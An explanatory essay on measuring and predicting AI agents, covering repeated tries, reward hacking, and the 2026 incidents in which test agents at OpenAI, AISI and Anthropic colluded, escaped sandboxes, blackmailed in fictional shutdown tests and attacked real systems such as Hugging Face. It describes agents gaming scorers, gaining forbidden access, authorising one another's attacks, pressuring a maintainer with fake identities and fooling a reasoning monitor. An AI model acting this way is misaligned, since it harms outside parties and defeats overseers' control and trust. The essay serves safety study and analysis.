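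One try can also change the conditions for the next. If an agent wrongly merges two folders, the next try starts with them already merged. Agents that share what they find can do better than the formula predicts, because later tries build on earlier discoveries. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that pooled their work across separate test runs without permission and achieved far more than any one of them might have alone. This was a single incident, not a controlled comparison, so it is weak evidence of how much agents generally gain from working together.

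Someone or something must also recognise when the model has succeeded. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or the last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

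A checker that makes mistakes weakens the benefit further. In 500 tries with a 0.5% success rate, the operator can expect two or three real successes. If the checker wrongly approves 1% of the failures, that adds about five false successes, so roughly two out of three approved results will be wrong. If it also misses half of the real successes, the chance of finding at least one drops from 92% to 71%. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which estimates what 21 models could achieve on 16 benchmarks if operators chose among models and repeated their runs, also warns that the errors and costs of real checkers reduce the gains.

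Benchmarks differ in how many tries they allow, which makes their scores hard to compare. Some of the security benchmarks in Epoch AI's index count a single try, while others count any success in 8, 12 or 16 tries. An agent with a 10% chance of succeeding on each independent try would score 10% on the first kind, and 57%, 72% and 81% on the others.

### Why two runs differ

Repetition can only help if the runs differ, and they differ partly because these systems generate text with some randomness. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If the furniture maker's agent begins by naming a folder after a client, it may sort all 40,000 files by client. On another run, it may begin with a year and sort them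 by date. Over a long task, such differences accumulate unless the agent corrects them.

Wording has a similar effect, because two instructions that mean the same thing to the office manager are different inputs to the model and lead to different probabilities. The harness also adds its own wording, which the operator may never see.

Turning off the deliberate randomness doesn't solve the measurement problem. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) turned it off and ran three models with four harness settings on the same 15 customer-service tasks for an online shop, once each. Changing only the harness setting moved the score of one model, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. But the noise from running each task only once was about 0.133, or two tasks, so part of that difference may have been luck. The paper therefore treats its results as rough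 estimates rather than proof that the settings differ.

### Consistent errors and random errors

Whether another run is likely to help depends on the kind of error. Hägele and colleagues measure this by writing

error = bias² + variance

and dividing the variance by the total. The result is the share of error that is random.

Automatic checks can score a coding agent's work, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the agent passes a check in a fraction p of its runs, its squared bias on that check is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. Two agents can both fail 10% of checks on average but differ in how much of their error is random. If the first always fails the same tenth of the checks, all its error is bias. If the second fails each check in a random tenth of its runs, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so 90% of its error is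 random. Running the agent again will usually fix a given failure in the second case but never in the first.

The study applied such measures to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and a questionnaire on AI safety. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone could have explained why the random share grew with length. To check, the researchers split the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half, and split the attempts at each software repair in the same way by number of actions. The longer half had a clearly larger random share, although it was about as accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions but, if anything, more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

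When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance, or random part of the error, fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. They point out that averaging is impractical for agents whose actions can't be undone.

Critics on the forum LessWrong raised two objections. In one, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the link between longer reasoning and inconsistency may come from the questions. A short chain of reasoning may plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could justify any of them, whichever model produced it. This is a fair objection to the claim that long reasoning makes models inconsistent, but it matters less to an operator, who can still expect the errors in long runs to be less repeatable.

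The other objection concerns the study's name for the random share, "incoherence". In the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, critics noted that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, while an excellent model that makes a few random mistakes would count as very incoherent. The researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They stressed that they had measured only how consistent a model's errors are, not how many it makes. A model can therefore improve while the random share of its remaining errors grows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models were more reliable on the tasks they could solve on five of six benchmarks, which is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' results.

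### The setting also changes what a model tends to do

A model's set-up affects what it tends to do as much as what it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym would compromise computer systems outside its task. OpenAI reports that this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's public product.

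OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls the experiments preliminary and identifies the harness as that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI compared this setup with the shorter, more generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models. The harness and instructions changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also writes that the propensity "can drop" this far, which leaves the average drop unclear.

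Even a hundredfold reduction may leave a substantial risk. If a model misbehaved in 10% of runs and the production set-up cut this to 0.1%, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 independent runs would still be 63%.

OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to take part in the out-of-bounds activity as their tasks got harder and as they used more reasoning. To find the limit of a model's capability, testers give it hard tasks and a large budget. These conditions can bring out behaviour that is rare in routine work, so a capability test may need stronger containment than operators would expect from ordinary use.

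### Best case and ordinary use

A test understates what a model can later do whenever someone gives the model resources that the test did not provide. AISI acknowledged that its 2.5-million-token cap and simple harness lowered its measured success rates. It kept the cap because without it models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the length of task they could handle. As token prices fall, other operators can afford budgets that only a well-funded laboratory could afford before, and the gap between the test result and what they can do with the same model grows.

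The same test can overstate what an ordinary user will get. Testers may tell an agent when its answer is right, count only the best of many tries, or spend more on a task than the result would be worth. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that benchmark tasks increasingly resemble the tasks developers train their models on, so a high score may not carry over to messier work.

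That paper also distinguishes an agent's average performance from its best, which require different tests. Estimating the average takes many runs. A few runs may be enough to find the best, with a person on hand to help the agent past incidental obstacles such as a broken connection. The office manager needs the average, measured in her own harness on files like hers. An attacker planning around a single attempt needs a similar measurement. A defender worried about a well-funded attacker needs the best case, and one worried about many attackers with little money needs to know what an agent can do on a small budget.

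Defenders rarely know which of these set-ups they will face. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as still immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on context, prompting and connected tools. Testing every model in every likely harness at every budget would be very expensive. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, but says it is an open question whether this can be done.

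## Why AI agents do things their operators did not intend

An AI agent may do something its operator did not intend even when it is able to do the task as intended. Much of the reason is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that favours whatever behaviour scores well. A program or another model usually assigns the score, because there are too many attempts for people to grade. The score is based on a measured result, so it reflects the operator's purpose only as far as someone managed to build that purpose into the measurement.

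Suppose a developer trains an agent to tidy shared drives like the furniture maker's and scores each attempt by how few duplicates remain. Deleting every file earns a perfect score, which is better than the agent would get by comparing files carefully. If the agent happens to empty a practice drive, training makes it more likely to do so again. The developer may notice and start deducting points for lost originals, but the agent can still get full marks by moving the duplicates to a folder that isn't checked, which accomplishes nothing useful. Each fix blocks one shortcut, and the developer has to anticipate the next before the agent finds it.

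### The boat that went in circles

Researchers met this problem before today's chatbots existed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that an agent that scored well would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

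Suppose, using invented numbers, that each target is worth 10 points and the course has 40 of them. A boat that races perfectly earns 400 points, and then its race is over. A boat circling in the lagoon earns 30 points a lap, so it is ahead after 14 laps. Circling is the right strategy under this scoring, and an agent that was better at the game would only have found it sooner.

Points along the way are a common aid, because an agent that gets a reward only at the finish may never reach it and so never learn. As DeepMind (2020) explained, such intermediate rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, a potential-based reward for moving from position s to position s′ is

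Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ measures how far along the course a position is. The boat gains points for going forward and loses them for going back, so a full circle earns exactly zero. That would have removed the incentive to stay in the lagoon. It requires a measure of progress, though, which is easy to write for a race track and very hard to write for "put everything in sensible folders".

### Reward hacking in current models

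Anyone watching the game could see that the boat was not racing. Shortcuts in current training are harder to spot, and operators would welcome some of them. OpenAI notes that finding a hidden efficiency is often what a good agent should do, which makes it hard to say where cheating starts.

Most of the observed cheating is simple, such as finding the answers on a public website. Some is more elaborate. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test only from the outside. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and submitted the copy. The grader gave this a high score, and training strengthened the behaviour. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using a website that didn't let users set the time. It explored the computer it was running on, gained control it was not supposed to have, and changed the time, which also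 earned a reward.

In the second case, the developer had mistakenly set a task that could not be done as intended. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but at the scale of its training some always get through. An agent that stops and reports the fault gets no reward, while one that forces its way past it gets full reward. When OpenAI searched the records of one training run, it found this kind of probing had become more frequent as the run went on.

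### The Hugging Face incident

That run contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the ExploitGym benchmark to measure their skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline on a program it was given. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI.

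The measures meant to isolate the agents failed. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its misuse filters turned off for the test. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. It still paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, and its largest planned training run remained on hold in late August.

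The agents were cheating, but accounts differ on what they hoped to find. OpenAI says a main reason was to look up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. So they looked for ways to make a stolen answer seem legitimate, and hoped to find clues in other people's ExploitGym results on Hugging Face.

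OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Many agents had held the answer they needed for days, and the effort did not improve their scores. Someone who knew only that these agents pursued high scores might have predicted that they would cheat and then stop. Predicting the attack would also have required knowing what the agents had wrongly concluded about the scorer.

### The other causes OpenAI names

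Besides reward hacking, OpenAI lists persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and goals that agents adopted from one another.

The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them may be solvable, although the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI had given some agents far more computing than its customers can buy, so these agents had days to try something else when a task was hopeless.

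OpenAI deliberately trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and unauthorised communication between agents seems to have grown out of that training. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised a substitute, often after one agent found a note that another had left for itself. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, while the rate of serious cases, such as passing data to agents on other tasks, rose sharply.

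Once agents could talk, they influenced one another. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the attack. More than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical. A few refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical".

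Some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the result would be useful to the other agents. Simple reward hacking does not explain this, because those agents gave up their own chance of a score. Wijk and colleagues found that agents wrote about helping their "peers". They suggest that training in collaboration may be responsible, but they did not investigate whether it was. A developer who tested the same model one agent at a time would probably not have seen this behaviour.

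The counts here are more reliable than the motives attributed to the agents. The three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They warn that the model made errors, tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint, and was one of the models involved.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed several unusual conditions at once, but those conditions had already appeared in training. In early May, an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on links it could not open tried to get around its restrictions. Four days later, another left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to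 act on several such warning signs. The people who led the response to a related outage in July did not know how much the messages mattered.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. AISI expected the agents to use the internet to download tools, but in 10 runs they used it to take a total of 19 unsanctioned actions.

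Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on somebody's vigilance.

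AISI asks readers to take its setup into account. It gave the agents internet access on purpose, so this was not an escape, and it switched off the developers' filters, so nobody can buy the models in that form. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought this was unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when, if ever, the agents treated their targets as real.

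### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth. Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

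In all four of Anthropic's cases, the instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it realised that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit, but the software running it did not let it. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

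In July Anthropic described the first three as "closer to operational failures" because the models had kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September and now sees two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and recklessness about harm.

The new assessment is based largely on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the record of an incident, sometimes after changing the evidence it saw. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its incident one at a time, without the history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. When researchers made the surroundings look more real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed,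 and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Opus 4.7 was different. It had recognised that the company was real and assumed that the exercise included it.

| What the researchers added to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
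| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

With the notice in place, nearly all of the remaining activity was reading rather than changing anything, so a single sentence from the operator would probably have prevented this model's attack. The research model's good behaviour was less dependable than it looked, because when Anthropic reran the moment where the model had stopped, it usually carried on.

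Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercises. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only after writing, correctly, that the situation was fake.

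The search for causes in training gave partial answers. Many training tasks use mock websites, where a model is right to conclude that it is in a simulation. Anthropic suspects that its models learned to draw this conclusion too readily. Mythos 5 used it to excuse a reckless or dishonest act in about 0.025% of its training episodes. That rate fell during training, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged the habit.

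Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably mattered more. It had trained two, one of them with some early exercises in accepting failure when a task has a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because employees found it more usable and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the normal variation between runs. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, it took a copy of the model from the middle of training and trained it further with a larger set of such exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released model averaged 4.1.

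### When narrow training has broad effects

In these incidents the agents overdid something their training had encouraged. Training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time. That was the intended effect, but the retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. It wrote, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and, according to Nature Asia, also found it in a Chinese open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

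*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that insecure code was only one of many possible triggers. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, and correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder for a developer to spot when checking training data by eye, had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

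The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the training must be drawing on something already in the model.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, picked out 1,000 whose activity had grown, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten had a strong influence. Strengthening the most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. On this account, the model had learned to imitate many sorts of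 character from its original training text, and training it on bad advice made the sort of character who gives bad advice more prominent, which also affected its answers on other subjects.

Later work supports much of this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found stories about villains and domination. Researchers who look inside a misaligned model may mistake a by-product of the bad training for its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this problem by extracting the persona before any such training and comparing its effect with that of a random control.

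Researchers dispute how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the misalignment but finds it more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, as Wang and colleagues had also found with about 200. But when the researchers evened out superficial differences in the training data, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. The internal signs they tracked also did not reliably show when misalignment would begin. Some of the apparent change in character may therefore come from the form of the data or the way researchers test for it.

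*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some hope of predicting a model's behaviour. Bad training caused damage that was broad but uneven across questions, and the model's internal activity on a question before that training helped to predict how it would answer afterwards.

These experiments used deliberately bad data, so they don't show that ordinary training has such effects. In the test closest to the incidents of 2026, Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks that allowed reward hacking. The model deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often, but it did not become broadly malicious.

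### Alignment training that carried over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model with a strong goal sometimes used unethical means to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests gave the model tools and a dramatic situation. They think the model lacked relevant training and so fell back on how AIs behave in the stories in its training data. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

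The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation very similar to those in the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

In another set of examples, the assistant faced no temptation and instead gave careful advice to a user who described their own ethical dilemma. Training on these examples achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. The rate went back up to 19% when the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had set for it.

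Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations like those in the tests and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The advice data gives better reason for confidence because the training looked so unlike the test. That confidence has limits, though, because Anthropic had been using these broader methods since Opus 4.5, and its four incidents all involved later models.

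### Missing limits or faulty aims

People disagree about the lessons of the 2026 incidents. Küsters, in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, argues that the risk comes from how much freedom people give a model to act on its own, rather than from the model itself. A good deal of evidence supports this. OpenAI's agents ran without the protections its customers get, and those protections can reduce such behaviour 100-fold. OpenAI also calculates that if its existing monitoring had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

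The other reading is that something is wrong with what the models try to do. An employee who finds a door unlocked does not usually go in and take the files. OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions about which route was allowed, and many wrote that they were breaking those instructions. Mythos 5 ignored evidence, though other copies of the same model could interpret it correctly.

Changing one factor at a time is one way to compare the readings. A note from the operator cut Opus 4.7's rate from 69% to zero with no change to the model. When the setting was fixed and the model varied, the rate of severe harm in Anthropic's simulated exercise ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight regular models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did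 so in 38% of runs. This is the best evidence that reward hacking in training can lead to attacks of this kind, although it comes from one specially made model in a simulation.

The agents' actions reached strangers because limits were missing, but the agents attempted those actions because of faults in the models. "Faulty aims" does not imply a secret plan. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four cases, but its models gave too little weight to people outside the exercise to stop. The fault went somewhat further in the OpenAI case, where agents took up the group's projects instead of their own tasks.

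An operator also can't always make up for a faulty model with better limits, because some of the limits are models too. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

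## Whether a more capable system can be predicted at all

Better tests and training would remove some of the surprises described so far. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that one kind would remain, because nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals.

The idea comes from science fiction. In a passage reprinted in *Vingean uncertainty*, the writer Vernor Vinge recalls that he never wrote his "important" story, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails once writers imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

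### The proof and its premises

Yampolskiy's proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition nobody is, so the supposition is false.

Step 3 of the proof works only if the person can predict every decision. A beginner can predict that a chess champion will take an undefended queen without being able to play like a champion. The proof therefore shows only that the person will get some decisions wrong. A forecaster who has an independent 90% chance of predicting each move correctly has only a 1.5% chance of predicting 40 in a row, but most operators would be very happy with 90% accuracy. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

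Steps 2 and 3 also treat predicting and choosing as the same skill. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that someone could get the exact moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, by working through all its calculations on paper. This would require no talent for chess. Similarly, a developer can run a copy of a model first to see what it does, although the copy must receive the same inputs, and even then the two runs may differ. Prediction can also be harder than choosing. Predicting a chess champion's every move would mean predicting their mistakes too, which requires an understanding of psychology as well as chess.

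*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* restates the proof in terms of world models. It argues that a smarter agent has a more accurate model of its surroundings, so a less intelligent observer, with a worse model, cannot predict what the agent will do. But an observer whose model is worse overall may still model this particular agent well. The essay considers a related objection, that the observer might use a simpler or faster method, and calls this conceivable but implausible in practice.

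The conclusion is still believable for an unaided person in a complicated domain, but it fails in very simple ones. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses knows the best replies, and a more intelligent player can't improve on them.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who plays about two games of chess a year, considers what he could predict about a game against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. He can guess that Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov won't leave himself open to checkmate on the next move. He is much surer that Kasparov will win.

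That last prediction does not come from the guesses about individual moves. Suppose Yudkowsky estimates the probability of each move Kasparov might make in every position, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn his forecast is the same for the computer as for Kasparov, but he expects to beat the computer easily. If Kasparov makes a move that seemed unlikely, he has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed, whereas an unlikely move by the computer is probably a blunder.

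Current AI agents are hard to place in this comparison because they are better than their operators at some things and worse at others. If the furniture maker's agent files a live contract under "Expired", it may have found a clause that the manager forgot, or it may have misread a date. She can't tell from the surprise alone whether to expect a better result or a worse one.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives a more everyday example. A friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. A commenter replied that this is not mysterious. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room near 20°C, though nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people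 are in the room. The prediction fails if the boiler is too weak or the dial is mislabelled.

### Knowing the goal

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who say we only need to know a system's goal to predict its behaviour are assuming what they have to prove. If a goal is just a summary of what a system tends to do, nobody can know it without first predicting the behaviour. If the system learned its goal in training, testers may have mistaken it for a different one. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth may start painting the ground red once it has access to red paint. Writing the goal in directly would solve the problem, but engineers don't know how to do that with current kinds of systems.

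The charge of circularity goes a little too far. People often infer goals from past behaviour and use them to predict new behaviour, and they find out when they are wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical limits on such inference for an idealised agent. The agent always chooses the action it expects to score best, the observer can measure the score, and the agent has learned the true effects of its actions in the setting where it is observed. The observer considers every model of the world the agent could hold that fits the observations. If one action is worse than some alternative under all of these models, the agent will not take it in a new setting. The paper calls an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if only one action is left.

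One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had. Two internal models fit all the observations equally well. Under one, A would now help 20% of patients and B 80%, while under the other, A would help 80% and B 40%. An observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

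The observer can rule out A only if two shares total more than 100%. The first is the share of training patients given B who had that blood pressure and recovered, and the second is the share of those given A who had it and didn't recover. Here the shares are 40% and 20%, so the observer can't rule out A. The total can exceed 100% only if more than half of the training patients had that blood pressure, so ruling out A requires the new condition to have been common in the old setting. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing if the observer knows only that something will change, and not how.

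### Knowing the limits

An observer who is unsure of an agent's goal may still know what it cannot do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine every move a chess program might play, but knows that it won't knock over the board. Physics also limits what any agent can predict. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks, so no intelligence could forecast the ball's path any further. But an agent that can move the disks may still get the ball where it wants, because controlling something doesn't always require a long forecast.

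Operators can also create limits. If the furniture maker's harness has no command that deletes or overwrites a file, the manager can be confident that the agent won't erase a contract through it, wherever the agent decides to put the contract. But she has to be right about the harness. The testers in the July incidents wrongly believed that their agents were offline.

### Arguments from computability

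Some researchers draw stronger conclusions from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this result to harm. For any program, someone could write a second one that runs the first and harms people if the first stops. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore solve Turing's problem too, so no such checker can exist.

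In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reason more directly with a model that contains a copy of the program used to check it, runs that copy on itself, and then does the opposite of what the check concluded.

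These theorems are about all programs. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, replies that engineers need to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have formally verified an entire operating system. Mathematicians have no general method for settling every statement either, but they have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the same reasoning rules out a method for recognising every program that behaves like a calculator, yet people still make reliable calculators.

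Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as input, so proofs about restricted programs would not cover it. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also, in principle, carry out any program, but that does not make people unpredictable in principle.

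CSER has the stronger logical argument, but proving something about a particular system still requires an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers can write such a statement for an operating system, but nobody has written one for "does not harm people".

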